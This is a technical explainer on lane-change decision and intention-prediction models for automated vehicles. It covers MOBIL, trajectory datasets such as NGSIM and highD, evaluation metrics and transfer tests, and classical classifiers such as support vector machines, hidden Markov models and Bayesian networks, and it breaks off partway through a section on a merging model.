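# Lane-change decision models for automated vehicles: from classical classifiers to deep learning, and the problem of generalising to new traffic

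## What a lane-change decision model does and how its generalisation is tested

A lane-change decision model is a computer model that takes the positions and speeds of the vehicles around a car and returns a decision to change left, change right or keep lane. Traffic engineers have built such models since the 1980s, at first to make simulated traffic behave like real traffic. Developers of driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles now need them too, because a car that drives itself on a motorway has to choose a lane and anticipate drivers who are about to cut in. *A Learning-Based Discretionary Lane-Change Decision-Making Model with Driving Style Awareness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a US government estimate of 240,000 to 610,000 lane-change crashes a year.

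Early models were hand-written rules. Most later ones are classifiers, programs that learn from recorded examples which decision goes with which situation. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that classical classifiers such as the support vector machine came first, and that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became prominent from 2018. Both kinds learn from examples recorded on a few stretches of road, but the car may drive anywhere. Generalisation is how well a model performs on roads, traffic densities or drivers that were not in its training data.

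### Deciding, executing and predicting

Zhang and colleagues divide a lane change into decision-making, trajectory planning and path tracking. A decision model covers only the first stage, which is deciding whether to change lanes and when to start. Trajectory planning then sets the curve the car will follow, and path tracking keeps the car on that curve.

A lane change is mandatory when the route or the road forces it, as at a merge or before an exit, and discretionary when the driver makes it for speed or comfort. Zhang and colleagues consider discretionary changes harder to model because they can happen anywhere on the road. The distinction is difficult to apply to recordings because they show "no reasoning, only events", as TU Delft's lecture slides *Lateral driving behaviour* put it. A driver who wanted to change lanes but found no gap looks the same in the data as one who was content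 to stay.

Intention prediction means predicting whether a human driver is about to change lanes. Choosing a lane for the automated vehicle is a different task, but researchers often use the same classifier for both, because its training recordings show what drivers did, not what they should have done. The classifier can therefore predict a neighbouring car's lane changes or make the automated vehicle imitate a typical driver.

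Using lane-change models both to predict what neighbouring vehicles will do and to decide what the automated vehicle should do creates a problem. A neighbour's sideways drift is an excellent sign that it is changing lanes, but the automated vehicle's own drift results from its decision and cannot help to make it. Human choices are also not always the best ones. The model of Zhang and colleagues matched human drivers' decisions in 98.66% of test cases. When the human changed lanes but the model would have stayed, the vehicle behind in the new lane lost more than 3% of its speed in 21.9% of cases, compared with 17.4% when the model would also have changed lanes. The difference is small, but some of the decisions counted as the model's errors may have been better for the vehicle behind.

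### Rules: gap acceptance, Gipps and MOBIL

Under the simplest rule, gap acceptance, a driver changes lanes if both the lead gap (the distance to the vehicle ahead in the target lane) and the lag gap (the distance to the vehicle behind in that lane) exceed some minimum. In 1986 the traffic researcher Peter Gipps built on this rule with a hierarchical model that first evaluates the reasons for changing lanes and checks the gaps only if those reasons warrant a change.

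Gaps alone are not enough, as Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, argue, because speed differences matter so much. Their own rule, MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), which they developed with Dirk Helbing, replaces gaps with accelerations. Write $a$ for a vehicle's acceleration now and $\tilde a$ for its acceleration after the change, with $c$ for the car considering the change, $n$ for its new follower and $o$ for its old one. The safety criterion is

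$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}},$$

so the new follower must not have to brake harder than a safe limit. The incentive criterion is

$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}.$$

Here $p$ is a politeness factor, the weight on other drivers' gains and losses, and $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold that stops drivers from changing lanes for trivial gains. The accelerations come from a car-following model, usually the Intelligent Driver Model:

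$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}$$

In this formula, $v$ is speed, $s$ is the gap ahead and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed. The other symbols describe the driver. For a "normal" driver, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give a desired speed $v_0$ of 120 km/h, a time gap $T$ of 1.5 s, a standstill gap $s_0$ of 2 m, a maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ of 1.4 m/s² and comfortable braking $b$ of 2 m/s². They set the safe limit at about 4 m/s².

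Suppose a car 5 m long is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), 50 m behind a truck that is doing 22 m/s. Another car follows 40 m back, also at 25 m/s. Traffic in the left lane moves at 30 m/s, with a lead gap of 40 m and a lag gap of 60 m. The formula gives these accelerations, in m/s²:

| Vehicle | If the car stays | If it moves left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | −1.19 | +0.95 | +2.14 |
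| New follower | +0.20 | −2.80 | −3.00 |
| Old follower | −0.41 | +0.36 | +0.77 |

The new follower brakes at 2.80 m/s², below the limit of 4 m/s², so the change is safe. With a politeness of 0.2, the incentive is 2.14 + 0.2 × (−3.00 + 0.77), or about 1.7. This exceeds any small threshold, such as 0.1, so the car changes lanes. With a politeness of 1, the incentive is −0.09 and the car stays behind the truck. Unlike a fixed minimum gap, the safety criterion also accounts for the new follower's speed. The lag gap must be at least 51 m if the follower is travelling at 30 m/s, but only 21 m at 25 m/s.

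For countries where drivers must keep right, Treiber and Kesting add a bias to the threshold, which makes a move to the left harder to justify. Even a hand-written rule, then, needs different settings in Germany and in California. (Some later models build MOBIL into a learned system.)

*Discretionary lane-changing behavior* (Jin, Knoop and colleagues, 2018) compared older, cruder lane-change rules with the behaviour of real drivers. It used 373 lane changes from half an hour of video of the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles, taken only from cameras away from the ramps. In traffic simulations of the 1990s, a vehicle could change lanes when three conditions were met: it would run out of room within a second, the other lane had a larger gap ahead, and the gap to the new follower exceeded the distance that follower would cover in one second. About 45% of the real lane changes met the first condition,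 38% the second and 60% the third. Many drivers moved into a smaller gap because that lane was going faster.

Jin and colleagues proposed instead that drivers change lanes if doing so will put them further along the road within nine seconds, judging by the present gaps and speeds of the two vehicles ahead. They report that this explains 76% of the lane changes, although 13 of those (3%) are cases they accounted for by watching the video, such as drivers making way for someone behind. Of the cases in which drivers kept their lane, 81% did not satisfy the rule. These figures are respectable for such a simple rule, but the researchers chose nine seconds using the same recordings on which they scored it. The rule is also far too permissive to predict lane changes. By the study's count, it was satisfied about 59,500 times, and drivers changed lanes in 288 of those cases (0.5%). The study did not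 test MOBIL, which does take speed into account.

### The recordings

A classifier needs trajectories, which record the position of every vehicle on a stretch of road several times a second. Much of the research uses three public datasets.

| | NGSIM freeways | highD | exiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Los Angeles (US-101), Emeryville (I-80) | six sites near Cologne | seven sites on German motorways |
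| Camera | fixed, on tall buildings | drone | drone |
| Length | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours | over 16 hours |
| Road | 5–6 lanes each way, with ramps | 2–3 lanes each way, straight | entries and exits |
| Speed | no vehicle averaged above 75 km/h | peaks near 80 and 120 km/h | no limit at four sites, 100 or 120 km/h at three |

NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is a US government programme intended for simulation rather than automated driving. The Federal Highway Administration wrote in *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) that the aim was to support "the development of microscopic driver behavior algorithms". Eight cameras on a 36-storey building filmed 640 m of the US-101 freeway on 15 June 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The section has five main lanes and, for part of its length, an extra lane joining an on-ramp to an off-ramp.

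Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, compared their German recordings with the two NGSIM freeways. NGSIM holds 9,206 vehicles, 278 of them trucks; highD holds 110,000, of which about 20,000 are trucks. NGSIM drivers crept along under a limit of 105 km/h and changed lanes 0.45 times per vehicle within the filmed stretch, against 0.10 in highD. So a model that moves from one collection to the other meets different speeds, a different mix of vehicles and a different rate of lane changes all at once. (Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between training data and the data a model meets in use.)

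NGSIM also has measurement errors. Its software tracked the fronts of vehicles across several tilted cameras, and Krajewski and colleagues found that its outlines rarely match the vehicles and sometimes enclose bare road. Errors are most common where one camera's picture joins the next. Some recorded accelerations are physically impossible, and some vehicles that were driving side by side are recorded in the same lane, which registers as a collision. Other researchers have published smoothed trajectories, but Krajewski and colleagues cite work by Coifman and Li showing that smoothing cannot repair many of the errors and that the vehicles need to be tracked again from the original video. Krajewski and colleagues were introducing a rival dataset, but Jin and colleagues also distrusted the NGSIM trajectories and took their measurements from the video with manual checks. Errors in sideways position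 matter most here because they can create or hide a lane change.

The drone recordings are cleaner, with a mean position error below 3 cm in highD, but they are also limited in what they cover. The highD team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. Each site covers about 420 m, and the median vehicle stays in view for 13.6 seconds. Of more than 11,000 lane changes, 5,600 were recorded from start to finish. The same institute at RWTH Aachen University later recorded exiD to cover what highD leaves out. Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)*, a documentation page for driving-simulation software, lists 92 recordings and maps the lane changes, which cluster sharply around the ramps.

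### From a trajectory to a labelled example

A classifier trains on situations paired with the right answers, so the trajectories must be cut into such pairs. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme. At a chosen moment $t$, the model receives the observation window, which is the stretch of trajectory from $t-W$ to $t$. The label is "left" or "right" if a lane change occurs within the prediction horizon, from $t$ to $t+T$, and "no change" otherwise. A longer horizon gives earlier warning, but the signs of a lane change are fainter. On highD, the paper's model's macro F1 (a score explained below) falls from 0.951 at one second to 0.887 at three.

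The choice of which moment counts as the lane change matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the decision, the start of the movement, the crossing of the line and the end of the manoeuvre. Because a camera cannot record the decision, they place it one second before the movement starts, which is a typical reaction time. Shi and colleagues define the start as the point where the vehicle is at least 0.2 m from the centre of its lane and then drifts steadily in the same direction for at least half a second.

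Many studies instead use the moment the vehicle crosses the line, which is easy to find, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it is often treated as the moment of decision. If a driver starts to drift at 10.0 seconds and crosses the line at 12.5, a model that predicts the crossing one second ahead already has 1.5 seconds of drift to work from, so it is recognising a manoeuvre already under way. Its accuracy will look high next to that of a model that has to make its prediction at 9 seconds, but the two figures measure different skills.

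### Scores

Lane changes are rare, so plain accuracy flatters. If 50 windows in 1,000 contain a lane change, a model that always answers "keep lane" is 95% accurate. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of lane changes the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

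A model that raises 60 alarms on those 1,000 windows, 40 of them correct, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as "keep lane".

Precision also depends on how often drivers change lanes, which varies from road to road. If the same model is used on a quieter road with 10 lane changes per 1,000 windows, and it still catches 80% of them and misjudges about 2% of the other windows, it raises 8 correct alarms and about 21 false ones. Precision drops to 0.28 and F1 to about 0.4, though the model is no worse at telling the two situations apart.

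### Three evaluations that look alike

Most papers hold back part of their data for testing, and how they divide it matters a good deal. Zhang and colleagues cut highD into two-second slices and drew 10% of them at random for the test. They describe no step to keep slices from one vehicle together, so the same driver, in the same traffic, can appear in both the training and test sets. Shi and colleagues trained on four highD sites and tested on the other two. This is a transfer test, which means training on one site or population and testing on another without retraining. It is a mild one, since all six sites lie around Cologne and the same team filmed them in the same kind of weather.

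Researchers may also retrain a model on a second dataset and report results there. Shi and colleagues did this with exiD and reached a macro F1 of 0.853 at three seconds. This is good evidence that the method works near ramps when trained on ramp data, but it does not show how the model trained on highD would perform at a ramp. The work can accurately be described as "evaluated on two datasets", which readers could easily mistake for a claim about generalisation.

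The more demanding way to test generalisation is to train a model on one dataset, freeze it and score it on another. A car faces the same situation when it leaves the region where its developers collected their data. If the developers first fine-tune the model on a little data from the new region, they are measuring how fast it adapts.

A model may score low in a new place simply because the traffic there is harder to classify. The transfer gap accounts for this by comparing two versions of the model on the same test set from the new place. It is the accuracy of the version trained there minus the accuracy of the version trained elsewhere. Suppose a model scores 95% at home and 85% abroad. If the same design trained abroad scores 87% on the foreign test set, the transfer gap is 2 points, and most of the 10-point drop comes from the difficulty of the foreign traffic. If that version scores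 96%, the gap is 11 points, and the original model has learned a good deal that holds only at home.

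## Support vector machines, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks for lane changes

Before deep learning, a typical lane-change model fed a few measurements picked by its designer into a classifier that could learn from a few dozen examples. One such system was built at Inria, the French computer-science institute, and is described in Kumar's 2012 thesis, *Learning Based Approach for Online Lane Change Intention Prediction*. It predicts what the driver of the instrumented car is about to do. *Learning-based approach for online lane change intention prediction* (Kumar and colleagues, 2013) reports that it gave an average of 1.3 seconds' warning of a lane change, and 3.29 seconds at most. The system ignores all other traffic, so it could not choose a lane for an automated vehicle.

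### Four measurements and a support vector machine

The test car, a Lexus, had a stereo camera behind the windscreen and software that tracked the lane markings. Kumar used four features: the car's lateral position in its lane and its steering angle, both taken from the tracker, and their rates of change. The thesis uses "steering angle" to mean the car's heading relative to the road, so a bend does not look like a lane change. Kumar left speed out of the final set, expecting it to be of little use because speed limits differ between motorways. Kumar relied on reasoning for both choices, the relative heading and the omission of speed, which were meant to make the model less dependent on a particular road.

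A single reading does not show movement, so the classifier receives the last 32 readings of each of the four features, covering one second of driving, as a list of 128 numbers. This window slides forward as the car drives. To make training examples of lane changes, Kumar cut windows from the period between two seconds before and two seconds after the car reached the lane marking. Many of the "left" and "right" examples therefore show a change that is well under way or already over.

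A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. In its plain form the boundary is flat. A kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two examples are, allows it to curve. Kumar used the radial kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \exp\left(-g\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right),\qquad g = 0.0625,$$

which equals 1 for two identical windows and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. At a squared distance of 16 it is 0.37. To classify a new window $x$, the machine computes

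$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i,x)+b$$

and takes the sign of the result. Here $x_i$ is a training window, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. Most weights end up at zero. The windows that keep a weight lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and are the support vectors.

The support vector machine thus classifies a new window by its similarity to stored ones. If the window resembles none of them, every kernel term is close to zero and the output depends on $b$ alone, whatever the car is doing. The model therefore has no basis for classifying the movements of a driver who drives very differently from the training drivers.

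There are three classes, so Kumar compared each with the other two and used the generalised Bradley–Terry model to convert the results into class probabilities.

### The Bayesian filter

On its own the classifier flickered. Kumar saw its answer go from "left" to "right" and back within six or seven readings, about a fifth of a second, which no car can do. A Bayesian filter suppresses such jumps by combining each new output with the probabilities from the step before. Write $M_t$ for the manoeuvre at time $t$, $Z_t$ for the window of measurements and $Z_{1:t}$ for all the windows so far. Then

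$$P(M_t \mid Z_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(Z_t \mid M_t)\sum_{m} P(M_t \mid M_{t-1}=m)\,P(M_{t-1}=m \mid Z_{1:t-1}).$$

The sum carries the old probabilities forward by one step, using a matrix of how often each manoeuvre follows each other manoeuvre. The factor in front, the likelihood, weighs the result by the new evidence. Kumar filled in the matrix by counting transitions in the labelled recordings (the thesis prints it with rows and columns exchanged):

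| From | To left change | To right change | To keep lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left change | 0.9920 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| Right change | 0 | 0.9920 | 0.0080 |
| Keep lane | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.9974 |

The zeros rule out a direct jump from a left change to a right one. To see one update at work, suppose the filter gives 5% to a left change, 1% to a right change and 94% to keeping the lane, and the support vector machine now strongly favours "left":

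| | Left | Right | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous probability | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| Carried forward by the matrix | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.938 |
| Output of the support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.0356 | 0.0011 | 0.1876 |
| New probability (product ÷ 0.2243) | 0.159 | 0.005 | 0.836 |

The figure 0.051, for example, is 0.9920 × 0.05 + 0.0013 × 0.94. The support vector machine alone would already have predicted a left change, but the filter still gives lane keeping a probability of 84%. If the same output arrives twice more, the probability of a left change rises to 40% and then to 70%, and the filter switches to predicting a left change. If the next output is instead 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, that probability falls back to 5% and the filter does not predict a left change.

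As a shortcut, this calculation uses the classifier's output, which is the probability of the manoeuvre given the measurements, where the formula requires the probability of the measurements given the manoeuvre. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, build a similar filter but correct for this by dividing the classifier's output by each class's share of the training data. The division makes no difference when the classes are equally common, as they roughly were in Kumar's training set.

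The matrix also shows how much a filter depends on its training data. A 0.0080 chance per step of leaving a lane change means that a change lasts 125 steps on average. At 32 readings a second, that is 3.9 seconds, almost exactly the four-second window Kumar used for labelling. The chance of leaving "keep lane" is 0.0026 per step, which means a new lane change every 12 seconds. Vehicles in highD change lanes roughly once every two minutes. On such a road, the filter's assumed rate of lane changes would be about ten times too high, making false alarms more likely unless someone re-estimated the transition probabilities from that road's data.

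Kumar recorded more than 200 lane changes on motorways near Grenoble. The main experiment used 139 recorded sequences, with 22 left changes, 24 right changes and 24 stretches of lane keeping for training and 69 lane changes for testing. The filter raised precision from 0.29 to 0.72, which means that about 170 false alarms accompanied the 69 correct ones before filtering and fewer than 30 after. The system caught every lane change with or without the filter (a recall of 1), and filtering shortened the average warning time by only about 0.02 seconds, to 1.27 seconds. Kumar attributes most of the remaining false alarms to jumps in the lane tracker.

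The warning time ends when the car reaches the lane line, so it includes any time the car spends drifting towards it. Shou, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* that models relying on lateral position or steering angle give less than five seconds' notice, because those signals appear only once the car is heading for the next lane.

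### Swapping the drivers

Kumar also trained the system on one driver and tested it on another, in one of the earlier transfer tests in the field. Recall was 1 throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver X | Driver Y | 0.78 | 1.00 s |
| Driver Y | Driver X | 0.55 | 0.95 s |
| Driver X | Driver X, first set | 0.82 | 0.97 s |
| Driver X | Driver X, second set | 0.65 | 1.07 s |

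Kumar calls these results almost the same and suggests that the parameter settings may explain the small variation. Calling them almost the same is fair for recall and warning time, but hard to accept for precision. A precision of 0.78 means about 28 false alarms for every 100 correct ones, while 0.55 means about 82.

It is unclear whether the change of driver caused the difference, because precision also varied from 0.82 to 0.65 between two sets of driver X's own driving. On driver X, the version trained on X scored between 0.65 and 0.82 and the version trained on driver Y scored 0.55, so the transfer gap in precision is between 10 and 27 points, provided the two sets of X's driving are comparable. No version trained on driver Y was tested on Y, so there is no baseline for judging the 0.78. The car, the camera and the region were the same in every test. The experiment therefore gives some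 reason to think that the system catches a new driver's lane changes, but it does not establish how many extra false alarms the system raises.

Precision varied just as unevenly with the amount of training data. It was below 0.3 with 11 lane changes, 0.70 with 29, 0.83 with 46 and 0.80 with 91, then fell to 0.42 with 119. Kumar chose the set of 46 because it did best on a common test set, which tends to inflate the reported score. More examples should not halve a classifier's precision, so the settings that suited 46 lane changes may have been wrong for 119.

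### Hidden Markov models

Kumar's filter is a hidden Markov model, and Kılınç and colleagues show the correspondence term by term for their own version of the filter. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on a state that can't be observed directly, here the driver's intention. It has a transition matrix for the hidden state, an emission model that gives the probability of an observation in each state, and starting probabilities for the states. Both filters give every state the same starting probability.

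The model assumes that the next intention depends only on the present one, and that the present observation depends only on the present intention. Kılınç and colleagues accept that these assumptions hold only approximately. The assumption about observations clearly fails in Kumar's system, because it classifies a one-second window five times a second, so consecutive windows share about 80% of their readings. The filter multiplies in each window as if it were new evidence, so its probabilities will tend to move towards 0 or 1 faster than the evidence warrants.

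Hidden Markov models had been applied to lane changes more than a decade earlier. In *A Driver Behavior Recognition Method Based on a Driver Model Framework*, Kuge, Yamamura and colleagues (2000) used a moving-base driving simulator to build such models of steering for normal lane changes, emergency lane changes and lane keeping. Researchers commonly train one model per manoeuvre and choose the one under which the observed steering is most probable. The hidden states then represent phases within a manoeuvre.

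Xie and Gao (2018), in *A Driving Behavior Awareness Model based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network*, tested three related models on the same real-road data. Fifty drivers covered about 18 km of motorway and city road in Beijing, and the researchers labelled 630 episodes by hand as left changes, right changes or lane keeping. They used 427 for training and 183 for testing. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right manoeuvre a probability of at least 90%.

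| Share recognised | Right change | Left change | Keep lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 69% | 70% | 87% |
| The same with Gaussian mixtures | 94% | 87% | 88% |
| Optimised dynamic Bayesian network | 96% | 94% | 90% |

Xie and Gao split the episodes at random, so the test measures performance on drivers and roads already seen in training. It also measures recognition rather than early warning, because the models typically classified the manoeuvre 0.1 to 0.35 seconds after its labelled start.

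### Gaussian mixtures as models of the observations

The plain hidden Markov model in that comparison describes the observations in each state with one Gaussian, or bell curve. Real lane changes do not fit a single curve well. If some drivers move across slowly and others briskly, their sideways speeds form two clusters, and one bell curve centred between them describes neither group. A Gaussian mixture adds several curves together:

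$$P(O \mid \text{manoeuvre } s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(O;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

$O$ is the list of measurements, and each component $i$ has a weight $w_i$, a centre $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ that gives its width and tilt. Each manoeuvre has its own weights, centres and covariance matrices. The usual fitting procedure, expectation maximisation, alternates between estimating which component each example belongs to and adjusting the components to fit those estimates. When Xie and Gao used three components instead of one, recognition of lane changes to the right rose from 69% to 94%.

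*Driver Intention identification based on Vehicle Driving State and Driving Behavior Interaction* reports that the same combination identified lane changes with an average accuracy of 90%, 1.5 seconds ahead for left changes and 1.4 seconds ahead for right ones. In the same data, the time drivers spent preparing to change lanes varied roughly in line with average speed. This matters for transfer because a fixed transition matrix encodes the durations typical of the training traffic, which will differ in traffic at another speed.

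Mixture models handle missing measurements well. If a lorry hides the car behind it, the model can integrate over that car's unknown position and speed, which for a Gaussian means deleting the corresponding rows and columns. A classifier such as a support vector machine needs a value for every input. Kılınç and colleagues tested filling the gaps with the value that the highD dataset uses for "no vehicle here", both in their mixture model and in gradient-boosted decision trees, a classifier that adds up many small trees. This filler makes a hidden car indistinguishable from an empty lane. For the mixture, integrating over the gaps gave higher accuracy than any way of filling them in.

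Gaussian mixtures work poorly with many features. Each component needs $n(n+1)/2$ covariance values for $n$ features, which is 10 for four features, 136 for sixteen and 406 for twenty-eight. On highD, Kılınç and colleagues found that adding the gaps and relative speeds of six neighbours to the car's own speeds and accelerations made their mixture model less accurate at every horizon from one to six seconds. Hiding neighbours at random raised the larger model's accuracy. The decision trees did become more accurate with the neighbours included, most of all at long horizons. The mixture's difficulty with neighbour data matters because the surrounding traffic could reveal a reason to change lanes before the car starts to do so.

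### Dynamic Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. This breaks the problem into smaller pieces, because each node requires only the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the graph at each time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. The hidden Markov model is the simplest case, with one hidden and one observed node per step.

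Xie and Gao used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates, to choose the network's arrows. The network recognised 96% of right lane changes and 94% of left ones, a modest gain over the Gaussian mixture. With around 60 test episodes per manoeuvre, the two-point gain on right changes amounts to about one episode, and the seven-point gain on left changes to perhaps five.

*A Dynamic Bayesian Network for Vehicle Maneuver Prediction in Highway Driving Scenarios* (2019) presents a network designed by hand, with three layers that follow the course of a driver's decision. The causal layer, $C$, holds reasons for and against a change, such as whether a neighbouring lane exists and whether the vehicles nearby are faster or slower. The manoeuvre, $M$, depends on it. The diagnostic layer, $D$, holds the visible consequences, such as the direction of sideways movement, the angle to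 the road and the distance to the lane line. The probability of the manoeuvre at the next step is

$$P(M_{t+1}\mid C,D)\;\propto\;P(D_{t+1}\mid M_{t+1})\sum_{M_t}P(M_{t+1}\mid C_{t+1},M_t,D_t)\,P(D_t\mid M_t)\,P(M_t\mid C_t).$$

This model has the same structure as Kumar's filter, except that its transition probability varies with the traffic and the road. It reduces every measurement to two or three values, so its probabilities can be learned by counting. To keep the output steady, the system reports a lane change only if all its predictions from the last second agree.

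On the two NGSIM freeways, the network reached a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of about 80%, which implies a precision of roughly 0.7. It gave an average of 3.75 seconds' warning, almost three times as much as Kumar's system, but part of this difference comes from how the two studies measured warning time. The network's warning time runs from the first alarm before the crossing, while Kumar used the alarm nearest to the crossing, which is the least favourable choice. The studies' figures do not show how much of the difference this explains.

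This split was also random. In each fifteen-minute recording, 80% of the vehicles that changed lanes went into the training set, so the test vehicles drove on the same road during the same fifteen minutes as the training vehicles. To turn measurements into categories, the designers chose the thresholds that made the nodes influence each other most. For the vehicle ahead, the best threshold on both freeways was 10 m, and the network treats a leader further away as absent. This is sensible in the heavy traffic of NGSIM, but at 100 km/h a car covers 10 m in about a third of a second. Few drivers follow that closely, so on a free-flowing motorway the node would show an empty lane nearly all the time. Retraining the probabilities alone would not fix this, because the threshold is set separately.

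### A support vector machine for the car's own decision

All the models so far predict what human drivers will do, mostly from sideways drift, which an automated vehicle cannot use to make its own decision. In 2019, Liu and colleagues used a support vector machine to decide for the automated vehicle. Its inputs represent the benefit and safety of a lane change, and tolerance. MOBIL covers roughly the same considerations with its incentive, safety limit and threshold, but uses a fixed formula instead of a learned boundary. Liu's classifier is of the same family as Kumar's, but its different inputs make it a decision model rather than a predictor.

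### Small data and hand-chosen features

These methods need little data by later standards. Kumar's system worked tolerably with 46 lane changes, and Xie and Gao trained on 427 episodes. Other small classifiers were attractive for the same reason, including the Bayes classifier and decision tree that one group combined for merging. The models are also easy to inspect and modify. An engineer can see that Kumar's matrix implies a lane change every 12 seconds, or that the 2019 network takes no account of a leader beyond 10 m, and can correct either by hand. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network for Vehicle Maneuver Prediction in Highway Driving Scenarios* simply omitted the road curvature node because the NGSIM recordings lacked that information.

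The models also output probabilities, so a planner can react differently to a 55% chance of a lane change than to a 95% chance. This is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that lane changes predicted at 80% happen about 80% of the time. The overlapping windows in Kumar's filter are a reason to doubt that its probabilities are calibrated. Kılınç and colleagues use held-out data to calibrate their filter's output.

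Someone has to choose the features, window lengths, thresholds and kernel settings for these models. Kumar had five settings to tune and estimated that trying every combination of 20 values for each, at one minute per trial, would take about six years, so the search was done in stages. When the labelling window was seven seconds instead of four, the classifier output "no lane change" every time. Hand-chosen features can help a model generalise, as when Kumar measured heading relative to the road, though advocates of deep learning later argued that shallow models like these generalise poorly.

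A designer can also keep the classifier and let a neural network find the features. In *Multi-Level Feature Extraction and Classification for Lane Changing Behavior Prediction*, Rastin and Söffker (2024) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, on 34 measurements from a driving simulator. They passed the compressed data to support vector machines, hidden Markov models, random forests and small neural networks. The small neural networks were best at predicting lane changes more than three seconds ahead. The same three drivers supplied the training and test data, so the experiment cannot show whether learned features generalise to new drivers better than features chosen by hand.

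Byun and Kong (2026), in *DNC-IMM*, kept the filter and added a neural network to adjust it to the current traffic. Their filter runs three motion models side by side, one per manoeuvre, linked by a transition matrix like Kumar's. They tested the system on highD recordings not used in training. With fixed parameters, macro F1 averaged 0.51 over horizons of one, two and three seconds, because the filter predicted lane keeping too often. The score rose to 0.94 when the network adjusted both the matrix and the likelihoods, compared with 0.91 for the matrix alone and 0.93 for the likelihoods alone. A recent hidden Markov model that gives extra weight to the latest observations scored 0.70 in the same comparison. The 0.51 probably understates what a classical filter can do, because it comes from Byun and Kong's own system with the network removed, and only the network received the gaps and speeds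 of neighbouring vehicles.

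## A merging model trained in Los Angeles and tested near San Francisco

Most of the classifiers described so far were tested on data from the same roads they were trained on. In *Analysis of Driver Merging Behavior at Lane Drops on Freeways*, Edara, Hou and Sun (2013) instead trained a merging model on data from the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles and tested it, without retraining, on data from I-80 in Emeryville, across the bay from San Francisco. Hou, Edara and Sun (2014) reported the same main results in a journal article, *Modeling Mandatory Lane Changing Using Bayes Classifier and Decision Trees*.

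The model is the core of a proposed assistance system for drivers who have just come off a ramp and have to leave the merge lane. The system advises them to merge now or to wait. Unlike Kumar's predictor, the model does not use the car's own sideways drift, so an automated vehicle could use it to decide for itself whether to merge.

### Five inputs, once a second

Four of the inputs describe the merging car's relation to two vehicles in the lane it is merging into. $\Delta V_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead minus the speed of the merging car, and $\Delta V_{\text{lag}}$ is the same difference for the vehicle behind. $D_{\text{lead}}$ and $D_{\text{lag}}$ are the lead and lag gaps. The last input, $S$, is the merging car's distance from the beginning of the merge lane.

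Edara and colleagues sampled each car in the merge lane once a second. They labelled each observation "merge" if the car was starting to move steadily towards the next lane and "non-merge" otherwise. A driver who waits for six seconds and then moves over supplies six non-merges and one merge. US-101 yielded 686 observations (373 non-merges and 313 merges) and I-80 yielded 667 (459 non-merges and 208 merges).

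The labels record only what drivers did, so a safe gap that a driver ignores before taking the next one still counts as a non-merge.

### A Bayes classifier built on nearest neighbours

A Bayes classifier picks the class that is more probable given the inputs. To do so it needs to know how densely past merges and past non-merges cluster around the present situation. Edara and colleagues estimated this from the nearest training examples. Picture each situation as a point in a space with five dimensions, one per input. A sphere around the present situation grows until it contains three past merges, and its radius is then $r_{\text{merge}}$. A second sphere grows until it contains three past non-merges, which gives $r_{\text{non}}$. The smaller sphere belongs to the denser class. Volume in five dimensions grows with the fifth power of the radius, so

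$$\frac{P(\text{merge}\mid x)}{P(\text{non-merge}\mid x)}=\left(\frac{r_{\text{non}}}{r_{\text{merge}}}\right)^5.$$

The classifier predicts "merge" when this ratio exceeds $C$, the penalty for a wrong "merge" divided by the penalty for a wrong "non-merge". Suppose the third-nearest merge is at a distance of 1.0 and the third-nearest non-merge is at 1.2. The ratio is then 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so the classifier predicts "merge" if the two penalties are equal, but "non-merge" if the penalty for a wrong "merge" is five times as large.

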